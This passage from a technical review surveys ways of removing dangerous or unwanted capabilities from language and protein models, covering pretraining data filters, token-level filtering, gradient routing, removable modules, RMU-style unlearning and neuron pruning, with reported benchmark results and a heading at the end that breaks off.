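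The order of the two steps probably made the problem worse. If the prompted classifier reviewed only what the small classifier had flagged, it could put documents back but couldn't remove any more. Suppose the small classifier flags 100 documents, and 60 of them teach facts that help with WMDP. If the prompted classifier clears 50 of those 60, the combined filter removes only ten of them. The prompted classifier could do this while following its own rules correctly, because WMDP covers precursors and neighbouring knowledge, which a paper can teach without containing anything about building a weapon. In that case, the slight rise in the WMDP score is probably due to noise or to the documents that replaced the removed ones.

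Developers can guard against this by testing a classifier on a labelled sample of the actual collection. They can also train a small model on the output of each candidate filter, since the model's performance is what matters. Chen and colleagues found the problem only at that stage. They had also checked samples of flagged documents and found that these matched the target, but such a check can reveal only the harmless documents a filter removes, not the dangerous ones it misses.

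### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

The third comparison involves a different subject and a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. The model has open weights and nearly three trillion parameters. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as Moonshot extended its training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

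Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. Given the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, the model has to make the program run code of an attacker's choice, with the usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 33.3 percent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

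This drop of 9.5 points doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which is a substantial loss for a score so close to the top of the scale. But the released model kept five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of that improvement didn't depend on the deleted material.

One likely reason is that general coding tasks teach the skills a model needs to exploit a flaw, such as reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program does with unusual input and continuing after failures. In the biology experiments, the worry is that removing a dangerous subject will damage the model's knowledge of related ones. Here, training on related subjects seems to have taught the model much of the dangerous one. The removal also came late, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on Kimi K3 and could still draw on whatever the older model had learned about security during pretraining.

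Moonshot AI's announcement does not compare the released model with the version trained with the security material on ordinary coding. The company reports that the released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. On the company's own test of long programming tasks, the released model scored 61.2 percent, up from 55.95 percent for Kimi K3.

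High coding scores therefore don't show that the removal left ordinary programming unharmed. Kimi K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, which could account for the whole rise in scores and also hide a loss from the removal. If the unfiltered version had scored 63 percent on the long tasks, the removal would have lowered the score by almost two points, and the released model would still have beaten its predecessor easily. The removal could also have improved coding, if Moonshot used the freed computing time for more general coding tasks. The model became worse at hacking in the experiment, but it is unclear how the removal affected ordinary programming, or how much worse the model became at defensive work, such as finding flaws in old code so that someone can fix them. Maier notes that this defensive work is one of Moonshot's own arguments for open release.

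Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which may undo its safeguards. Filtering resists fine-tuning better than safeguards added after training do, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the effect of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing.

### What other developers disclose

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had publicly mentioned filtering dangerous material out of their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they judged whether the filter had worked. Anthropic's description of its experiment gives some of these details, but not how much text the filter removed, and it doesn't describe the filter used for any particular Claude model.

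O'Brien and colleagues attribute this silence to competition and to the risk of copyright lawsuits, since describing a filter in detail also reveals what is in the training data. The comparison is also expensive because it requires a second pretraining run. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, but training one of the largest commercial models just once costs far more. Removing data from a later training stage is cheaper to test because both versions can start from the same pretrained model.

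Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed with those genomes included. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data and measured the effect. The model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins.

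Maier proposes asking other developers to publish comparisons like Moonshot's. The request would be more useful if it also covered the abilities the developer meant to keep. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would mean running the two existing versions on the same ordinary coding tests, with no further training.

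## How finer filters and larger models change the result

A filter that deletes whole documents discards harmless passages along with dangerous ones, and it leaves dangerous passages in documents that are mostly about something else. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested whether filtering single tokens does less damage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026). They used medicine as the forget domain because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability but could learn some medicine. Biology represented the useful neighbouring subject a developer would want to keep.

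The boundary between the two subjects was partly a choice. Rathi and Radford counted diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology, childcare or non-medical biochemistry. They trained all the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

### How to label a token

Training a token classifier requires text in which every token is labelled. Rathi and Radford got these labels by applying a sparse autoencoder to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Only a few features are active for any one token, and many correspond to a recognisable topic. Claude models described each feature and picked out those that concerned medicine. The researchers then discarded features with unreliable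 descriptions, which left 600 medical ones.

A token counts as medical if at least two of these features are at least four standard deviations more active than usual. A token next to a medical one then also counts as medical if at least one medical feature is active for it, and this step repeats until no more tokens qualify. The label can therefore cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

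Running Gemma over an entire pretraining collection would take too much computation, so the researchers used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two small language models that read the text in opposite directions, because it may need the words on both sides of "virus" to tell whether the term refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse filters. These coarser labels are useful for dangerous subjects, because a small open model may have no clear features for those subjects.

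Only about 23 percent of the documents had no medical tokens. A separate document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting those documents would therefore discard about one non-medical token for every medical one, and would leave the medical tokens in the other documents.

### Ignoring a token or hiding it

Once a token has a label, the developer can make the model ignore it or hide it from the model. Ignoring it, which researchers call loss masking, means leaving the token in the text but dropping its term from the loss:

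$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i}(1-m_i)\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other. If "insulin" is flagged in the sentence "The nurse gave her insulin before breakfast", training no longer pushes the model to predict that word. The model still reads it when predicting "before breakfast", so it can learn something about how people use the word. Hiding, which Rathi and Radford call removal, also replaces the word with a placeholder. The model then learns nothing from the word, but has to predict the rest of the sentence with a gap in it.

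Words that a model reads but is never trained to predict can still affect it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training set with plausible but wrong words, which made the model's predictions worse. Dropping the loss on exactly those words recovered none of the damage. Keeping the loss but marking the wrong words, so that the model could recognise them as it read on, recovered about 40 percent. The inserted words were errors rather than facts about a subject.

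Hiding also worked better than masking for removing medical capabilities. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until the loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. This took about four times as many tokens after hiding as after masking, and 13 times as many as after a common unlearning method.

### What the finer cut saves

To compare token and document filters fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, models trained with the token filter had a lower loss on biology papers than models trained with the document filter. One would expect this if half of each deleted medical document is harmless, since some of that half is likely to be biology.

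They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions, but there are so few of these that the drop could be noise. It had no visible effect on MMLU's other sciences or on subjects such as history. Document filtering produced about the same scores on these subjects but left more medical knowledge in place.

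A Claude model judged free-form answers to common health questions and found the token-filtered models correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and peer pressure. All the models did about equally well on ordinary instructions.

A separate test gives a less favourable picture of token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same subjects and the same source of text. Their document filter removed 20 percent of the tokens. Their token filter hid 15 percent, or 20 percent for the largest model. The table gives changes in loss relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. "Other web text" means documents that the document filter would keep, and the last two columns give the loss on the right answers to exam questions:

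| Parameters | Filter | Other web text | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | −0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.02 | +0.80 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 224 million | Token | +0.03 | +0.61 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | Document | −0.02 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 521 million | Token | +0.03 | +0.72 | +2.61 |
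| 1.03 billion | Document | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| 1.03 billion | Token | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 |

The token filter raised the loss on both medical and biology questions about twice as much as the other filter did. With either filter, the increase on biology questions was 24 to 35 percent of the increase on medical questions. By this measure, the token filter was no more selective.

This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal medical loss. To raise medical loss as much as the token filter does, a document filter would have to delete much more text, and biology loss might then rise faster. But even without those extra deletions, Glarou and Jaggi found that document filtering raised the smallest model's loss on biology abstracts about 1.3 times as much as its loss on medical papers.

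The small changes on other web text have a simpler explanation. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the document-filtered models saw 25 percent more of the text the filter keeps. That much extra text would lower the loss of the 521-million-parameter model by about 0.04, according to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, if the deleted documents had taught it nothing useful about the rest. If they had been as useful as average text, the loss wouldn't have changed. The loss fell by 0.02, so the medical documents were apparently about half as useful as average.

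The token filter replaces hidden tokens with placeholders, so the model gets no extra text to make up for them. The formula predicts that learning from 15 percent fewer tokens would raise the same model's loss by about 0.03, which matches the increase Glarou and Jaggi measured. The formula was fitted to other text, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that most of token filtering's harm to general performance comes from having fewer tokens to learn from. A developer with spare text could make up for that by training longer.

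### The effect of model size

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with hidden tokens. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. The model trained with document filtering therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the one trained with hidden tokens did about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million.

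The losses are much closer together than the compute figures. On ordinary text, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 2.4 for the largest of these three sizes, 2.9 for the middle one and 4.5 for the smallest.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. As models grow, a filtered model improves at medicine more slowly than an unfiltered one because it has little medical text to learn from. Part of the trend is arithmetic. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute increases, so even a constant gap in loss corresponds to an ever larger ratio of compute. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the document filter's effect on medical questions didn't grow between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, and its effect on biology questions showed no trend either.

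Filtering is less effective when it starts partway through training. When Rathi and Radford started loss masking 40 percent of the way through, it was about ten times less effective than masking from the start.

They also warn that the trend with model size could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The largest open models now have several hundred times as many.

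### Why hiding tokens made refusal training easier

Developers usually also fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests. The experiments with toxic text gave some reason to fear that filtering would make this harder, because models trained on less abuse were worse at recognising it, and training on toxic text made toxic behaviour easier to remove later. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

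All the models went through refusal training on the same examples, three times each with different random seeds. The model with hidden tokens then refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and didn't refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model didn't learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

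Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model with hidden tokens only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It has almost never read words such as "insulin", so a question that contains them stands out. A model trained with loss masking has read these words throughout pretraining, which may be why it did no better than the unfiltered model. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the documents it keeps, so the model knows the words but little about the subject. This probably blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar, although the researchers didn't test this.

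Toxic text is different because it consists mostly of ordinary words. A model trained without abuse has still read nearly all the words in an insult, so it can't recognise the insult by spotting unfamiliar words. It has to judge how the words are used, and examples of abuse help it learn to do that.

Rathi and Radford checked their explanation by training probes on the models' activations. Probes on the filtered models distinguished medical tokens from others nearly as well as probes on the unfiltered models, and the small gap closed as the models grew. But with token filtering, the probes were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

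Removing the knowledge made the broad refusal, a safety measure applied later, work better, with no visible increase in refusals of ordinary questions. This contradicts the usual expectation of a safety tax, in which making a model safer makes it less useful. However, the models were small, and consumer health questions are easy to recognise. Requests for help with a weapon may be harder to recognise because they can use everyday words or describe the task indirectly.

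### Removing viruses from protein models

Some of the most direct evidence about model size comes from models of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string, and researchers use these models to predict the effects of mutations or how a protein folds. Because the same abilities could help someone alter a dangerous virus, some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data.

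The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open both excluded viral sequences from the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and making predictions about them. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that ESM3-open's developers also left out data on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a study in which Maiwald and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the design of ESM-2, an earlier open protein model, and a collection of almost 50 million sequences. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans (0.1 percent of the collection). A broader one removed all viral proteins (0.9 percent), and the broadest also removed similar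 proteins from other organisms (4.8 percent in total). All models trained on about 315 billion tokens.

The next table shows what removing all viral proteins did to the model's performance on viruses. The last column is the change in the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and the ranking found in laboratory experiments:

| Parameters | Loss on viral proteins (nats) | Correlation for viral mutations |
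|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

Loss is measured in nats when its formula uses the natural logarithm. A rise of 0.173 nats means the probability the model gives to the right amino acid falls by about 16 percent on average. Here the gap in loss itself widened with model size, so the trend isn't just a result of converting loss into compute. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the rise at 3 billion parameters. The unfiltered models were better at predicting retroviruses than any other viral family, so filtering had more performance to remove there.

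On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size, which would move a probability of 0.150 for the right amino acid to about 0.149 or 0.151. The correlation for non-viral mutations was also nearly unchanged. Training on viral proteins therefore seems to have helped the models very little with other proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, the effect was mostly limited to those families, so training on some viruses didn't help much even with other viruses.

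Broadening the filter had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much (0.161 nats versus 0.102). The loss on non-viral proteins hardly changed, but in a domain with more transfer, removing 42 times as much data could substantially raise the loss on the data that is kept.

Maiwald and colleagues also restored the models' viral abilities by fine-tuning them on the removed proteins. At 650 million parameters, this raised the non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than the filtering had changed it. This is probably because the fine-tuning data was entirely viral, so the models began to lose some of what they had learned about other proteins. A developer who plans to filter a model and later add the subject back for approved users should check for this, and could probably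 reduce the damage by mixing non-viral proteins into the fine-tuning data.

### Did removing viruses improve the rest?

One non-viral ability, contact prediction, appeared to improve. The task is to predict which amino acids at least 24 places apart in the chain touch when it folds. For each protein, Maiwald and colleagues took the most confident predictions, as many as the protein had amino acids, and measured the share that were right. Removing all viral proteins raised this share on non-viral proteins by 0.73 percentage points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion, and also raised it in the smallest model. On viral proteins, it lowered the share by 1.70 points at 650 million parameters and 2.80 at 3 billion.

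The 0.7-point gain probably didn't come from extra training on the non-viral proteins. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of those steps on non-viral proteins. But the researchers added no new proteins, and filtering removed only 0.9 percent of the sequences, so each remaining protein got only about 0.9 percent more training.

The other possible explanation is that filtering frees capacity in the model. If so, removing more data should help more, and the gain should be largest in the smallest models, just as junk text did the most harm to the smallest model that Mohri and colleagues trained. The protein results don't fit this explanation well. At 650 million parameters, the four filters changed non-viral contact prediction by between −0.57 and +0.73 points. The largest gain came from the filter that removed 0.9 percent of the data, and removing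 4.8 percent did not improve on it. Across model sizes, the improvement appeared at the smallest and the two largest, but not in between.

When the researchers fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter models on viral proteins, non-viral contact prediction improved by another 0.21 to 0.44 points, even though refilling the capacity should have reversed the gain. But the non-viral loss got worse, so whether learning about viruses helps or harms the rest of the model depends on the measure.

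Chance may be a better explanation than either. Maiwald and colleagues found highly significant gains across the 1,403 non-viral proteins they tested, but with one run per model, those gains could still come from variation between runs. The classifier that turned the models' activations into contact predictions learned from only 20 proteins, which adds more variation. If two runs on the same data can differ by half a point or more, the whole range of results across the four filters could be noise.

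To test whether the gain is real, a developer would first have to train several filtered and several unfiltered models with different random seeds, which takes little compute at 8 million parameters. If the gain survived, the developer could then shorten the filtered runs by 0.9 percent, so that each non-viral protein got as much training as in the unfiltered runs. If the gain disappeared, it would have come from the extra training; otherwise, the result would suggest freed capacity or an end to interference from the viral data. Repeating the test with larger models would show whether the gain fades as capacity becomes less scarce.

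## Removing a capability from the weights

A filter has to find the unwanted text before training starts, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. A developer can instead train on all the text and then remove the unwanted knowledge from the weights. This is easier if the developer trains the model to store that knowledge in a few reserved weights.

### Reserving weights for a subject

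After each example, the training software calculates a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to shift every weight. It normally applies the whole list, so knowledge of a subject such as virology ends up spread across the network. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) propose applying only part of the list. They add neurons to some layers and train the network so that, in those layers, text on the unwanted subject mainly changes the added neurons. After training, they delete these neurons and briefly fine-tune the model on other text to repair some of the damage.

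When a model is trained to store one topic in a reserved part of its network, it tends to store related text there too. Cloud and colleagues trained a model to represent the word "California" with a single number in its activations. Although they had selected only that word, the same number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved part helps to predict one word, it also reduces the errors on related words, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

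Deleting the neurons can badly damage the model at first. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues selected 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" and reserved 80 neurons in each of eight layers for them. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on web text and retrained it on two samples of the biology text. After that, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

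In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published a refined method called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few neurons in each layer, along with one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The developer sorts the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
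|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network can work without them because it was trained that way on the safe text.

The earlier method blocked the error signal at chosen neurons, which also distorted the updates to the layers before them. Selective masking calculates the whole gradient as usual and then discards the unwanted part. In a test on Wikipedia, the earlier method ended with about the same losses as a filtered model had a fifth of the way through training.

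### Removing a language when labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues tested what happens when a classifier misses some of the unwanted text. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, then removed the models' knowledge of Spanish. Filtering would have left the unlabelled stories in the training data, and even a few of them taught a filtered model a good deal of Spanish.

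Selective masking was much less sensitive to missing labels. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The remaining weights held less than one percent of what the unlabelled text could have taught the model. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

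Removing Spanish more thoroughly also made the model somewhat worse at English, even though the two languages have few words in common. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's final loss on English matched that of a filtered model 80 percent of the way through training.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Biology overlaps more with neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. Wikipedia's classifier gave each article only one label, so articles labelled as medicine or chemistry also contained some biology.

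They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter deleted only the biology articles, while the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
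|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A high figure for biology is the intended result. In the other rows, a positive figure is a loss and a negative one is a gain.

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to the neighbouring subjects, but it harmed them much more than the weak filter did. Absorption may cause some of this harm. It draws missed biology into the reserved weights, but it could also draw in useful medicine, which the developer then deletes.

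Both filters improved performance on culture, geography and history. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the training budget, because the filtered models spent more of their steps on these subjects. But the weak filter allowed only about 4 percent more training on everything else, which probably accounts for less than half of a gain equivalent to 10 percent more compute. The rest could come from freed capacity in a fairly small model, or from error in the curve that converts loss into compute.

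Masking had the opposite effect on these distant subjects, wasting about 5 percent of the compute (the paper also gives 6 percent). For a developer who already has a working filter, the relevant baseline is the filter rather than an unfiltered model. Against that baseline, masking wastes about 14 percent of the compute on distant subjects but removes the capability more thoroughly.

The removal was hard to reverse. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the unfiltered model's loss on biology, the same amount as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with a common unlearning method after training needed only 13 million.

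### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related design on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core that is always on, each other $E_i$ is a module for one subject, and $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. When a virology paper comes up in training, the virology module always learns from it. The core and the other shared weights learn from it only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. This improves the model's virology when the module is on, but leaves more virology behind when it is off.

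The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and a dataset of 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They measured the difference as a compute ratio, the fraction of the ordinary model's training that would have given the same loss, so 1 means no change. On general text, the filtered model had a ratio of 0.99, and the modular model did about as well. The four subjects made up only 1 percent of the data, which may be why performance on general text fell less than in the Wikipedia test.

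The two methods also removed the sensitive subjects about equally well when every document had a label. When half the labels were missing, the modular model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 and the filtered model's was 0.85. Filtering also needs a separate training run for every combination of subjects a developer wants to offer, while the modular model needs only one run.

Switching the modules on and off also lets researchers test for interference without training a second model. Roland and colleagues found that the model performed about equally well on virology with only the virology module on as with all four modules on. Gradually turning up a module restored the model's ability in that module's subject and left general performance unchanged. So removing a subject neither helped nor harmed the rest of the model. However, the training encourages this result because it sometimes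 switches on a random module while the model processes general text, which trains the core to work equally well with or without it.

At larger sizes, the modular models still closely matched the filtered ones. They stayed close to the ordinary model in general performance but fell further behind it on the removed subjects, as in the token-filtering experiments. At 5 billion parameters, the modular model did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute this to their training settings and think the true value is close to the filtered model's. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so the gain is not good evidence that removing the other subjects helped. They also don't know how fine-tuning the model into an assistant would affect the separation.

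### Unlearning after training

A developer who has not prepared a model in this way has to change weights that many subjects share. One common method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning on two sets of text, one about the forget domain and one general. The model learns to minimise

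$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\lVert h(x)-c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's activations in one layer when it reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is what they were before the edit. The first term pushes activations on the forget text $F$ towards a random direction $u$, with $c$ setting how far. The second holds activations on the retained text $R$ in place, with $\alpha$ setting its weight. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) says that the developer chooses the target before fine-tuning starts. Changing it at every step makes the pushes cancel out. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a close variant of RMU. Accuracy on the WMDP exam fell by 27.9 points with a fixed direction, but by only 1.3 points when the direction changed at every step.

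Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, introduced this approach in the same paper. Their first version used a calculated direction instead of a random one. They took the model's activations on a prompt calling it a novice at, for example, bioterrorism, and subtracted its activations on a prompt calling it an expert. The table shows their results for two open models, along with two older unlearning methods, SCRUB and LLMU. The first three scores are percentages, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10:

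| Model and treatment | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unedited | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, method of Li and colleagues | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Yi-34B, unedited | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, method of Li and colleagues | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

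The new method brought both models close to chance on the dangerous subjects and lowered MMLU scores by 1.5 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger. Some subjects close to the target had larger losses than these averages. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science but did much worse in virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

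Other methods cause similar losses. Dang and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell by 4 to 6 percent with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget text badly, and by 2.5 to 3.5 percent with their variant of RMU.

### Why neighbouring subjects suffer

When a model reads about how a virus enters a cell, its activations represent proteins, membranes, cause and effect, and English grammar as well as the virus. RMU pushes all of these towards the same random direction. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for treating all features alike, even when several kinds of knowledge share them.

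The second term of the formula protects shared features only if the model uses them when processing the retained text. Li and colleagues collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but the method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on text too close to the forget domain restored the unwanted knowledge. General text protects grammar well and college biology somewhat, but it protects ordinary virology very little.

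A 2025 method tries to leave shared features out of the edit altogether. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* starts from the fact that the update to a layer's weights is the product of two lists of numbers, the activations $a$ entering the layer and the gradient $g$ at its output. The method uses statistics to find the directions that are common in each list, and removes them before calculating the update. In symbols, this is roughly

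$$\Delta W \propto (I-P_g)\,g\,a^{\top}(I-P_a)$$

where $P_g$ and $P_a$ pick out the common directions and $I$ leaves a list unchanged. If every biology text activates a direction for "protein", the edit ignores it and changes only what is specific to the facts it targets.

In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, this method disrupted general performance 30 times less than Circuit Breakers, a leading alternative. It also reduced accuracy on dangerous biology facts 30 times more, measured after an attempt to restore that knowledge. We can't tell from these ratios how many points of general performance a model loses under either method. The result also applies to removing particular facts, and removing a whole field such as virology may disrupt general performance more because the field may have fewer features that nothing else uses.

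### Pruning neurons

Instead of retraining a model, a developer can delete the neurons that matter most to the unwanted ability. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each neuron by comparing its average activity on two sets of text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average size of activation on forget text}}{\text{average size of activation on retained text} + \epsilon}$$

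The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method deletes the 2 percent of neurons with the highest scores, measures activity again and repeats. Measuring again helps because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones.

They used this method to remove programming from several open models while trying to keep general text prediction. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tested, they could reduce accuracy at predicting the next token of code by about 35 percent while accuracy on general text fell by 5 percent. When code accuracy fell by 80 percent, general text accuracy fell by about 20 percent. Increasing the perplexity of code 64-fold doubled the perplexity of general text, a rise of 0.69 in the loss on the retain domain, so removing this much programming ability seriously damaged the whole model.

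The damage depended on how much the two abilities had in common. It was harder to separate Python from other programming languages than to separate programming from general text. In image classifiers, recognising birds was easy to separate from recognising everything else. How well abilities could be separated also depended on where the pruned neurons were. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, the falls in code and general accuracy differed by up to 59.6 points when the researchers pruned ordinary neurons, and by up to 28.4 when they pruned neurons in the attention heads.

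### Removing false knowledge

None of the edits described so far clearly improved the rest of a model. Unlearning can do so most simply by removing something false. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) tested its unlearning method on RESTOR, a benchmark that trains a model on false statements about well-known subjects and then checks whether unlearning restores the right answers.

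Their method uses a saved copy of the model from before it saw the false documents. They fine-tune this copy on the documents, which changes its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and subtract that change from the final model's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The earlier copy gives a cleaner estimate of what a model learns from the documents, because the final model has already absorbed them. Rezaei and colleagues report that their method produced models that behaved more like ones never trained on the documents than existing methods did. The earlier copy could come from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier in training.

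Here, the model recovers because it loses the unwanted knowledge, as it does when a developer removes wrong labels. But unlearning only restores correct answers the model could give before, so we can't expect it to make the model better than one that was never trained on the false documents.

### Unlearning that improved in-context learning

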